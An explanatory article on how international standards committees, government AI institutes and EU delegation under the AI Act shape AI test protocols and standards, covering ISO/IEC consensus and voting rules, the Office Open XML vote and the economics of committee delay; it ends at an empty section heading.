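# How technical working groups shape international AI standards and safety tests

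## Standards, test protocols and the groups that write them

Technical working groups are small groups of experts who write the text of standards and test methods. In artificial intelligence (AI), they work within international standards organisations, government institutes and industry consortia, and they produce much of the detailed international guidance on how to test an AI system. Separately, governments have sent leaders and ministers to discuss broad aims at AI summits in Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026).

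If the governments at such a summit declare that advanced AI should undergo safety testing, whoever designs the tests still has to decide nearly everything about them, and so decides in practice what "tested for safety" means. To test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks, for example, they have to choose a list of break-in tasks, whether the model may use hacking tools, and how many attempts it gets. The number of attempts matters because a model that fails every task on its first attempt may solve several when given ten attempts. They also have to decide how to mark a half-finished break-in and which score should worry a government.

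### What a test consists of

Together these choices make up a test protocol: the tasks, settings, tools, scoring rules and reporting that determine how someone tests an AI system. The closest thing to an official definition comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network), through which nine countries and the European Union work on shared test methods. Its guide for independent evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), uses "evaluation protocol" to mean the full set of procedures in an evaluation, including how evaluators choose test items, format prompts, query the model and score its outputs.

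A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred science questions with an answer key, used to compare AI systems. Two evaluators can use the same benchmark and report different scores for the same model because one wrote clearer instructions or allowed more attempts. NAAIMES recommends identical scoring in all cases but is more cautious about standardizing prompts and settings. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, which makes it a poor way to measure the most the second model can do.

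Working groups also choose what a test covers. The Network's guide covers automated evaluations, in which software (often another language model) marks the answers, and it deals mostly with what models can do. It leaves out deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task. It also leaves out most of the special problems of testing AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the members will give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance. A government that treated the 2026 guide as a complete safety test would learn very little about how a model behaves under attack.

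### Standards, laws, guidelines and company policies

The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The World Trade Organization's definition, reprinted in ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook 2022* (2022), leaves out the requirement of consensus and adds that compliance is not mandatory. The mandatory counterpart is a "technical regulation". Here, a standard means a published document of agreed requirements, definitions or methods, voluntary unless a law or contract relies on it.

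Unlike a standard, a law is passed by a legislature, binds everyone within its scope, and is enforced by courts or regulators. The difference is smaller when legislators attach legal consequences to following a standard, as the European Union does.

A guideline is advice that a body publishes on its own authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described its adoption as voluntary. Standards committees also collect comments, but NIST alone decides what to do with the comments it receives, and no other country has a vote. An agency can also publish several guidelines in quick succession. In August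 2026, NIST (2026) announced another framework, for assessing the real-world impact of many kinds of AI systems. The Network's guide is also a guideline, though it has ten members behind it.

A company policy binds only the company that adopts it, and management can rewrite it. But it may be more precise than any public text, because an AI developer knows its own models and can test them before outsiders get access.

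All four labels describe a document's status, not its quality. A developer's in-house test could later appear in an agency's guideline, pass through a standards committee and eventually support a legal requirement, with almost no change to its wording.

### The kinds of body

Formal standards organisations have done this work the longest. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are countries, each represented by one national body that casts its vote. These bodies include the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) and the British Standards Institution (BSI). A technical committee is responsible for standards in one field and votes on drafts, which its working groups write and revise. ISO and the IEC share one committee for AI, SC 42.

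In Europe, a parallel pair of organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, also produces AI standards, notably on security. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with governments as members, while the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association in which individuals and companies, rather than countries, develop the standards. The IEC reports that ISO, the IEC and the ITU brought together more than 300 participants from 65 countries for an International AI Standards Summit in Seoul in 2025, where they issued a joint Seoul Statement. This summit was separate from the one governments held in Seoul in 2024.

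Government measurement and safety institutes are a younger group. They can run tests themselves, whereas standards committees only write documents. CAISI is the AI centre of NIST, the American measurement agency. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and publishes tools for testing them. CAISI and AISI both belong to the Network, which dates from November 2024 and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea and Singapore.

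Industry and nonprofit groups supply many of the tasks and methods. MLCommons is a consortium that builds benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has published an example protocol for evaluating agents, and NAAIMES refers evaluators to that protocol for matters its own guide doesn't cover.

These bodies share ideas, and often people, partly through liaisons, which let an outside organisation follow a committee's work and contribute to it without a vote. ISO's page for SC 42 lists ETSI, the ITU, the IEEE, the European Commission, MLCommons, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among the organisations with the fullest form of liaison, which includes the right to nominate experts to working groups. The European Parliament has a narrower form, at the level of a working group.

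NIST has begun to write "zero drafts", early texts that it develops with public comments and intends as a basis for formal standards. One covers AI testing and evaluation, and NIST wants it to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards on the subject.

NIST has similarly influenced the Network. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations, and NIST (2026) later wrote that the preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including the draft of AI 800-2. NIST has an interest in describing its influence this way, but the Network's guide supports the claim by naming AI 800-2 as the most notable of the documents it builds on.

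### SC 42 from the inside

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint technical committee that ISO and the IEC run for information technology. Though formally a subcommittee, it does the work of a technical committee. JTC 1 resolved to create it in 2017, and it held its first meeting in Beijing in April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) defines its scope as standardisation in the area of AI and tasks it with leading JTC 1's AI programme and guiding other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications.

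ANSI holds the secretariat, which circulates drafts, organises meetings and records decisions. Wael William Diab, also from the United States, has chaired the committee from the start, and the current term runs to the end of 2027. The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' common rulebook, require the chair and the secretariat to set their national positions aside (ISO/IEC, 2026). The 2026 edition is the first to give both organisations a single set of procedures, and it took effect on 5 October 2026, according to 濱岡 (2026), a Japanese member of the team that maintains the Directives.

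A national body can join ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 as a participating member, which must vote and contribute to meetings, or as an observing member, which receives the documents and may comment and attend. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members, with 6 published documents and 22 in development. The committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 participating and 26 observing members, 40 published documents and 61 active projects. More than 800 experts take part in the committee's work, and about 250 people attend its plenary meetings, half of them online. About a third of the member countries are developing countries.

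SC 42's five working groups (WG) and the six active joint working groups (JWG) it shares with other committees do most of the writing.

| Group | Subject | Shared with |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | |
| WG 2 | Data | |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI-based systems | JTC 1/SC 7, software engineering |
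| JWG 3 | Health informatics | ISO/TC 215, health informatics |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | IEC SC 65A, industrial systems |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | ISO/TC 37, language and terminology |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment schemes | ISO CASCO, conformity assessment |
| JWG 7 | Financial systems | ISO/TC 68, financial services |

National bodies and liaison organisations appoint the experts, but under ISO/IEC rules an expert appointed by a national body acts in a personal capacity and does not officially represent it. The group cannot adopt a standard. It reports to the committee, where the national bodies vote. ANSI still urges American companies to send people to such groups in the IEC, because the experts there refine a proposal before countries vote on it and then address the resulting comments.

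The full committee gets through a lot of business quickly. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists resolutions 344 to 377, all taken in one week in Versailles and unanimous unless the record notes otherwise.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has published forty documents, but not all of them set rules for testing. Of the eight published between its 2024 and 2025 plans, four are full International Standards. The other four, two technical specifications and two technical reports, carry less weight. The eight documents cover data quality, impact assessment, auditing, explainability, unwanted bias, environmental sustainability and the benefits of AI. None is a protocol for testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. JWG 2 is preparing a series on testing AI systems and expects one part, on systems that continue to learn, to be five years or more away.

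SC 42 has also maintained a special group for cooperation with its European counterpart, JTC 21, under the Vienna Agreement, which allows ISO and CEN to develop standards together. JWG 4, which works on keeping equipment safe when something in it fails, plans for SC 42, its IEC partner and JTC 21 to vote jointly on one series of documents.

### From a draft to its effects

A draft on AI testing needs consensus in a standards committee before it affects anyone. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of those concerned, and it does not require unanimity. Legislators may then rely on the text through delegation, writing a general duty into law and leaving the committee to supply the detail. If the text contains a test protocol, much depends on who holds design authority, the power to decide what evaluators test and which tasks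 and scoring rules they use. The committee's vote does not show who held that authority while the experts were drafting.

A rule's effect can change after publication. Drift occurs when a rule's text stays the same but its effect shifts because the world it applies to has changed. For example, a required benchmark that once separated strong models from weak ones no longer does so when every new model passes it. Lock-in occurs when an early choice persists because switching has become too difficult, even if an alternative would be better. Revision can correct drift, but each new version of a test makes its results harder to compare with earlier ones, and the difficulty of switching is itself a reason to delay revision. Influence is harder to observe than drift, lock-in or revision, because an AI developer that runs a certain test may have taken it from a working group, may be fulfilling a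 promise made at a summit, or may have designed the test itself and then brought it to the working group.

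## Consensus: how a committee turns a draft into a standard

The chair of an ISO or IEC committee normally decides whether it has reached consensus, without a vote, after consulting the people who manage the project. National bodies vote later, when the draft goes to them, and fixed numerical rules determine the result.

The definition of consensus in the current ISO/IEC Directives also requires the committee to try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, so general agreement isn't enough if the committee never considered the objections.

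An objection counts as "sustained opposition" only if someone raised it at a meeting with minutes, an important part of the interests concerned keeps it up, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. Suppose a draft on AI testing requires ten attempts at every task, and experts from four countries object that small laboratories can't afford this. The committee's leaders decide whether those laboratories are an important part of the interests concerned. If they aren't, the leaders record the objection and carry on. If they are, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, since under the Directives sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

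SC 42 had 49 participating members in 2025. If approving a standard required unanimity, any one of them could block it, while a simple majority rule would let 25 override the other 24. Committees make many of their ordinary decisions by a simple majority of the participating members voting, but they don't approve standards that way.

Committees can also treat silence as agreement. If the secretariat expects no controversy, it circulates a proposed decision for four weeks and considers it approved if nobody objects. A single objection from a participating member forces a vote, so one country can prevent approval by silence but can't block the decision on its own.

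### From proposal to publication

| Stage | Who decides | Time for votes, comments or publication |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two thirds of participating members voting | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
| Preparation of a working draft | The working group, by consensus | None fixed |
| Committee draft | The chair, judging consensus among participating members | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies, by vote | 12 weeks |
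| Final draft | All national bodies, by vote | 6 weeks |
| Publication | The ISO and IEC central offices | 6 weeks |

A company or a single researcher can't propose a standard directly. The proposal has to come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, the management boards or chief executives of ISO and the IEC, or an outside organisation with the fullest form of liaison. MLCommons, which has that status in SC 42, could therefore propose a standard but couldn't vote on it.

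The proposer nominates a project leader and should supply a first draft, or at least an outline. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the participating members that vote for the proposal must commit experts to the work. About a tenth of the members can therefore be enough to staff a project, if two thirds of those voting approve it. A member that votes against the proposal must give reasons or its vote doesn't count, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether those reasons are sound.

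The experts then write the working draft. The project leader manages the work and usually leads the discussion of the text. A project editor, if the committee appoints one, edits the draft on the group's instructions. Committees could previously run projects directly, but since 5 October 2026 every project has had to belong to a working group. ISO (2026) justified the change partly by members' need to see who is doing what.

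When the group agrees on a draft, the secretariat sends it to the committee's members for comment. This is the main opportunity for countries to change the technical content. Within four weeks of the comment deadline, the secretariat compiles the comments and proposes discussing them at a meeting, circulating a revised draft, or moving on to the enquiry vote. If it proposes either of the last two, it must show what it did about each comment. Two participating members that disagree with the proposal can force a meeting.

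The committee has to respond to every comment but doesn't have to accept any. A country could ask for a new scoring rule, receive a written refusal and have no further recourse at this stage unless others support it. The committee keeps circulating drafts until the chair finds consensus or the project is abandoned or postponed. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus, approval by two-thirds of the participating members who vote can be enough to advance a revised draft.

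At the enquiry stage, every ISO and IEC national body may vote, even one that doesn't belong to the committee. A body that votes no must give technical reasons, and one that votes yes may not make its vote conditional on changes. The committee must make every attempt to resolve negative votes but only replies to comments attached to a yes vote, so a body that badly wants a change has some reason to vote no.

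If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it needs them, the chair either sends a revised text to a final vote or repeats the enquiry. Nobody can change the technical content at the final vote, and the committee keeps new comments for the standard's next periodic review.

### What a convenor can do

Convenors run the working groups. The committee appoints them for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms, and like the chair they must set their national positions aside. The committee's chair, not the convenor, decides when a draft is ready for the national bodies to vote on. But a working draft leaves the group only when the experts have reached consensus, and the Directives provide no ballot to determine this, so someone in the room has to judge it, usually the convenor or the project leader.

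The agenda also gives convenors influence. For an in-person meeting, experts must submit contributions three weeks ahead, and the final draft agenda follows a week later. The group can consider a late document only if all the experts present agree, so an expert who discovers a flaw in a test ten days before the meeting may have to wait for the next meeting to raise it. A convenor could also schedule a disputed scoring rule for the end of a long day, when people are ready to leave.

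An objection counts as sustained opposition only if someone voiced it at a minuted meeting. The convenor or project leader ensures that the minutes go out within four weeks, and they count as approved if no comments arrive in the four weeks after that. An expert whose objection is missing from the minutes has to point this out before that second period ends.

Convenors may also propose skipping the committee stage, after consulting their experts. The chair makes the final decision and should refuse if consensus or quality would suffer. Skipping the stage saves months, but countries that sent no experts then see the text for the first time when they have to vote on it.

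A participating member that thinks the leaders have misjudged the committee can appeal within eight weeks. Appeals about drafts must concern a question of principle or a threat to the reputation of ISO or the IEC. Work on the draft continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote, so an appeal can delay publication but can't prevent the vote.

### The approval rule

A draft passes the enquiry vote, and later the final vote, if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of the votes cast by all national bodies are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count in either calculation.

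The two conditions require at least two yes votes for every no among participating members, and at least three for every no among national bodies as a whole.

Suppose 20 participating members vote yes, 10 vote no, and no other country votes. The draft passes the first test, because 20 out of 30 is exactly two thirds, but fails the second, because 33% of all the votes are negative. If ten observing members also vote yes, the negative share falls to 25% of 40 votes and the draft passes, even though no participating member has changed its vote. A no vote from one more observing member would defeat the draft, because 11 of the 41 votes, or 27%, would then be negative.

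When only participating members vote, the second test is stricter because it requires three quarters of them to vote in favour. Yes votes from other countries can lower that requirement, but never below two thirds. Abstentions by opponents are even more effective. In the ballot with 30 voters, the supporters needed ten extra yes votes to win, but persuading four of the ten opponents to abstain would also have been enough, since that would have left six negative votes out of 26, or 23%.

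A country's single vote hides any disagreement at home. NIST reported that in a 2008 ballot on a Microsoft file format, the American body voted yes after 11 of its members voted in favour, four voted against, one abstained and one did not vote. The international count did not show that more than a quarter of the American members who took a side had opposed the text.

### Office Open XML

The format was Office Open XML, which Microsoft had designed for word-processing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It came up for a vote in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, under the same two thresholds that apply today. Microsoft first took the specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as an Ecma standard. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to JTC 1 under a "fast-track" procedure for existing standards. National bodies had one month to review the text and five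 months to vote. The procedure skipped the working-draft and committee-draft stages, where they could have settled their differences before voting.

The vote closed on 2 September 2007, and Microsoft's OOXML proposal failed both approval tests. Among participating members, 53% of votes were in favour, and 26% of all votes were negative, according to the ISO announcement preserved in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007). Andy Updegrove, a lawyer who followed the dispute closely, reported in *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* (2007) that 17 of the 41 participating members voted yes, 15 voted no and nine abstained. Abstentions did not count, so Microsoft needed 22 of the remaining 32 votes.

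The second test was much closer. Microsoft said in a press release, which Updegrove reprinted, that 51 national bodies had voted in favour, or 74% of the votes that counted. That implies 18 voted against. If one of them had abstained, the negative share would have been exactly 25%. Microsoft called the result strong global support. That was true of the number of countries, but support was weakest among the committee's own participating members.

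The votes came with 3,500 comments. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 separate issues, and delegates met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 to deal with them, at a rate of more than 200 a day. According to ISO (2008), they discussed the issues that national bodies considered most important, such as accessibility and date formats, and voted on the rest. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes. This time 75% of the participating members' votes were in favour and 14% of all votes were negative, so the standard passed.

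Some people complained about who had voted. Computerworld New Zealand's *Critics* reported that JTC 1 had 30 participating members when the fast-track process began and 41 six months later. Many of the newcomers had taken little part in international technology standards before. Updegrove found that nine of the 11 newcomers voted yes in 2007, while Ecuador voted no and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. He suspected that Microsoft had encouraged them to join, but acknowledged that he was inferring the motive from the votes.

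Without the newcomers, the 2007 result among participating members would have been eight in favour and 14 against, or 36% instead of 53%. The proposal failed either way. It passed in 2008, and the published figures indicate that it would have passed without the newcomers too. BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) listed the 24 participating members that voted yes, eight of which were newcomers. At 75% approval, 24 yes votes mean eight no votes. Without the newcomers, there would have been 16 yes votes and at most eight no votes, so approval would still have been at least two thirds. The second test would have come out the same because the newcomers could have voted as observing members.

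The late arrivals therefore widened the margin but didn't decide the vote, at least if everyone else would have voted the same way without them. Established members decided it by switching from no or abstention to yes after the Geneva meeting. The revisions may have satisfied some of them and others may have given in to lobbying, but the vote totals don't show how many switched for each reason.

The clearest damage was to the other work of SC 34, the JTC 1 subcommittee for document formats. It had also gained participating members just before the 2007 vote, and its ballots needed at least half of all participating members to take part. In the next three ballots on other subjects, Poland was the only new member to vote yes or no, according to BetaNews' *Open XML Negatively Impacting ISO Standards Body* (2007). Colombia abstained twice and the rest didn't respond. Updegrove told eWeek that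 since the new members arrived, only the Office Open XML vote had drawn enough participation to pass.

The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of the Open XML standard. The technical boards of ISO and the IEC let publication go ahead because the appeals had too little support, according to ThomasNet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard*.

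Office Open XML met the voting thresholds, but the result is hard to call consensus. A quarter of the participating members that did not abstain remained opposed, and four countries appealed. The fast-track procedure had skipped the stage at which a chair must consider sustained opposition, and the Geneva meeting was too short to replace it.

A participating member that fails to vote on a draft or a proposal now gets a reminder, and it becomes an observer if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. It can ask for its old status back after 12 months. This should prevent the kind of paralysis that SC 34 suffered, but the Directives still allow a country to join at any time, including shortly before an important vote.

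In October 2026 an "adoption process" also replaced the fast track. Two thirds of the participating members voting must agree to consider the outside document before it goes to an enquiry vote. If the comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, but the document can still go through the normal stages, from working draft onwards, if the submitter has accepted that route. A text that attracted 3,500 comments would probably have gone through those stages rather than a single week of meetings.

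Under the new process, any participating member of SC 42, or an organisation with the fullest form of liaison, may propose an existing document from any source if the document's owner consents. A mature benchmark from outside the standards organisations could quickly become an international standard, but countries that wanted to change its tasks or scoring would have to send it through the slower process.

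### What delay costs

Committees are slow partly because their members disagree about which solution to adopt, even when all would prefer a common standard to none. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner (1988) modelled this situation in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*. In their model, two firms each prefer their own technology but would rather accept the other's than end up with incompatible products. In the committee version, they negotiate until one gives in. In the market version, either firm can irrevocably adopt its own technology and hope the other follows.

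An invented example shows how the two versions differ. Each firm gains 10 if both use its technology, 6 if both use its rival's, and 2 if they use different ones. Each round of delay reduces their eventual gain by a tenth. In the committee, each firm either insists or concedes in each round, and a coin toss decides if both concede. If both follow the same strategy and neither could do better by departing from it, each concedes with a probability of about 14% per round. They always agree eventually, but they need nearly four rounds on average, and the expected gain is about 6.3 each.

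In the market, each firm has about a 56% chance of moving in each round. They finish in 1.2 rounds on average, but 38% of the time both move at once and end up with incompatible technologies. Each firm's expected gain is about 5.6. The committee is slower but does better because it avoids incompatibility.

Farrell and Saloner reached the same conclusion in their model. The market was faster, but the committee was more likely to produce a common standard and performed better overall, even after accounting for the value of speed. A mixed system, in which the firms negotiate but either may break away and adopt its own technology, performed better still. The possibility of a breakaway puts pressure on the talks. AI testing somewhat resembles the mixed system, since NIST and the Network publish their own guidelines while SC 42 is still drafting.

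The example also shows how much the firms lose through the committee's delay. If they had tossed a coin at the start, each would have expected a gain of 8, which is 2 more than either could have had by conceding immediately. Bargaining used up most of that difference.

Evidence that such conflicts cause delays comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its working groups also proceed by consensus, but countries do not vote. Between 1993 and 2003, the IETF became slower at producing standards. This could have been because the technology had become more complicated or because the internet had become a business.

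In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe separated the two explanations by comparing different kinds of IETF document. Companies have more reason to fight over standards, which carry the organisation's endorsement, than over informational or experimental documents, which do not. Growing technical complexity should slow down both. Simcoe also measured how far people from companies, rather than universities and other noncommercial bodies, dominated the discussion in each group. Greater commercial involvement was associated with longer delays for the standards, but not in the same way for the other documents. He concluded that conflicts over who would benefit explained much of the slowdown.

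This is good evidence about the IETF, though Simcoe couldn't assign companies to working groups at random, and commercially important standards may be harder to write for other reasons. It is weaker evidence about SC 42, where national bodies can end an argument with a vote. But the mechanism should apply to AI tests too. A company whose model scores well under one set of rules has a reason to hold out for them, and so does a company that would have to rebuild its testing system to follow different rules.

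Holding out can help a committee choose the better proposal. Farrell and Simcoe (2012), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, considered proposals whose quality only their sponsors know. The sponsor of a better proposal is willing to hold out longer, which helps that proposal win. The harm from delay can still outweigh the improvement, in which case choosing at random would be better. They found that a neutral party with the power to break deadlocks can improve on both waiting and random choice, even without knowing which proposal is better. A committee chair who can override sustained opposition has roughly this role, if the chair is neutral.

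Delay is useful when it produces information. National bodies need several weeks to consult their own experts, and laboratories need time to check whether the same test gives them the same result. The Directives exclude time spent on interlaboratory testing from a project's development time, which could help a text such as ISO/IEC 42119-8, on assessing the quality of generative AI systems. Delay is harder to defend when an objector repeats an argument that the group has already answered, or offers no alternative wording.

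Formal waiting periods take up little of the total time. A project must reach the final vote within 36 months of entering the committee's programme, and the minimum periods for comments and voting before then total 20 weeks. The committee can use the rest for writing, testing and arguing. JTC 21, SC 42's European counterpart, fell so far behind that its parent organisations shortened its procedure.

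ISO and the IEC automatically cancel projects that miss the 36-month limit, though a project for an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The deadline puts pressure on members that want a standard, but it helps a member that would prefer none, which needs only to keep the argument going until time runs out. The models of Farrell and his co-authors leave out this kind of opponent, because everyone in them wants some agreement. The rules give such a member no veto, but it could have one in practice if a cautious chair keeps circulating new drafts.

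A committee in this position can settle for a Technical Specification, a document for subjects still under development. Two thirds of the participating members who vote must approve it, and the rule about a quarter of all votes doesn't apply. In the hypothetical ballot of 20 to 10, a Technical Specification would have passed without votes from observing members.

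## Delegation: how laws come to depend on committee texts

Legislators delegate when they write a general duty into law, leave another body to work out the details, and attach a legal effect to following that body's text. JTC 21 writes some texts that have this effect and others that are only advice. Its planned overview of how the AI Act standards fit together is advice. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* lists it as purely informative, with no presumption of conformity, so a company can ignore it without any legal disadvantage.

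Legislators can also mention standards without giving them much legal effect. A law that only requires companies to explain how they take account of international standards makes a mere reference to them, because no company improves its legal position by following a particular standard. A useful test of whether legislators have delegated something is whether a change in the committee's text would change anyone's legal position.

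### From the AI Act to the Official Journal

Since 1985, EU legislators have set essential requirements in law and left the technical detail to European standards. The AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets credit. Article 15 of the Act requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but contains no figures or tests. A company that sells CV-sorting software can't tell from the Act how many errors are too many, or whose CVs it should test the software on.

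The Commission gets the missing detail by sending the European standards organisations a standardisation request. In May 2023, when the AI Act was still a bill, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these as risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission did not replace the request with one that matched the final law until June 2025, so JTC 21 worked for two years from a request that predated the law.

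The request is the Commission's main chance to steer the work before drafting starts, since it sets what the standards must cover and when they are due. During drafting, Commission officials can attend JTC 21's meetings but don't vote or write text, according to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. By then, seven officials had registered as observers, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems that would later lead the Commission to reject a draft. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months.

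Once CEN and CENELEC deliver a finished standard, the Commission compares it with the Act and the request. It can hire outside consultants for this, but for the AI Act it has chosen to use its own staff, who work from the consultants' checklist. They check, for example, that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that the tests are reproducible. The Commission can accept the standard, accept it with restrictions, or refuse it, but it can't rewrite any of the clauses.

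If the European Commission accepts the standard, it publishes the standard's number and title in the EU's Official Journal. This citation gives the standard its legal effect, called the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. If an authority suspects that such a company's CV-sorting software breaks those requirements, the authority has to prove it. A company that uses its own method instead has to persuade the authority that the method is good enough.

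Following the standard remains voluntary, but the consequences of not following it depend on the type of system. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, a provider can certify its own system whether or not it follows the standard. Providers of high-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can self-certify only if they have applied harmonised standards or specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise they need an outside body to assess the system, which takes time and money.

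A committee can also pass part of the decision on to companies. Under Article 9, providers must reduce risks until those that remain are acceptable. According to *AI Risk Management*, from the German national standards body DIN, the draft standard on risk management requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability but doesn't specify acceptable levels. The committee has therefore left companies most of the question that legislators gave it, though it still controls how they must reach and justify their answers.

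### What the Court of Justice settled

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a harmonised standard is law. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors and ceilings. The builder sued, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the European standard for such stone.

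The Court could answer only if the standard was part of EU law, and the Court held that it was. Private organisations had written the standard, but they were implementing a directive at the Commission's request and under its supervision. The standard also had no legal effect until the Commission published a reference to it. Under that reasoning, the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text before citing it. The Commission later moved these references from the Official Journal's "C" series, for notices, to its "L" series, for legislation.

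The ruling did not make the standard binding on everyone. The presumption concerned whether the stone could circulate freely in the European market, and the Irish courts could still decide under their own contract law whether the supplier had delivered goods of adequate quality. Similarly, if a customer sued over a faulty AI system, the seller could not win simply by showing that it had followed a harmonised standard.

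People should be able to read standards that are part of the law, but CEN and CENELEC's members sell them. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety and the release of nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards organisations, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling, finding an overriding public interest in access to standards that form part of EU law.

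The judgment did not settle whether copyright protects such standards, or address how committees write them. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026 from Teresa Anjinho, points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts because they have no legal effect before citation. The inquiry arose from a complaint about the secrecy of JTC 21's work. In November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

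### The February 2025 review and the missed dates

In February 2025, two months before the standards were due, about a dozen officials from the Commission's AI Office and research centre reviewed all the drafts against the checklist. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the relationships between the standards, and the standards' structure and scope. The Commission did not say which drafts had these problems.

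JTC 21 has to find wording that is specific enough to test against but general enough to cover systems that have little in common except their legal category. Requiring only that accuracy be suitable for the intended use would repeat the law and give a company nothing to test against, while a particular error rate might suit exam scoring but make no sense for robot-assisted surgery.

The committee had also taken on extra writing in 2024, when it declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and the IEC. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21, attributed the decision to "the specificities of the European context". The Commission later found the international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the Act's purposes. A joint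 text might have been quicker to write but still failed the Commission's review, so the decision doesn't show that JTC 21 caused its own delay.

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. They also missed the revised request's August deadline, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025, their technical boards adopted an exceptional package of measures to deliver the standards by the last quarter of 2026.

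CEN and CENELEC told JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The drafts would then go out for public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard without the usual formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* described this as a temporary measure that kept the process open, since all national members and stakeholders could still take part in the enquiry.

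Several members of JTC 21 objected to fast-tracking the drafts. They warned that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus and could seriously harm standardisation, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS. The drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the topics on which the experts were finding it hardest to agree.

The objectors have a good point about the comments. Under the October package, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote even when experts have found something that needs changing, which ISO and IEC rules don't allow. A national body might vote for a standard on bias but point out that one of its measurements misses a common kind of discrimination. CEN and CENELEC would still publish the flawed measurement, and if the Commission cited the standard, companies could rely on it until the next version came out. The main remaining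 safeguard is the Commission's assessment, but the Commission also wants the standards quickly.

### How late standards changed the law

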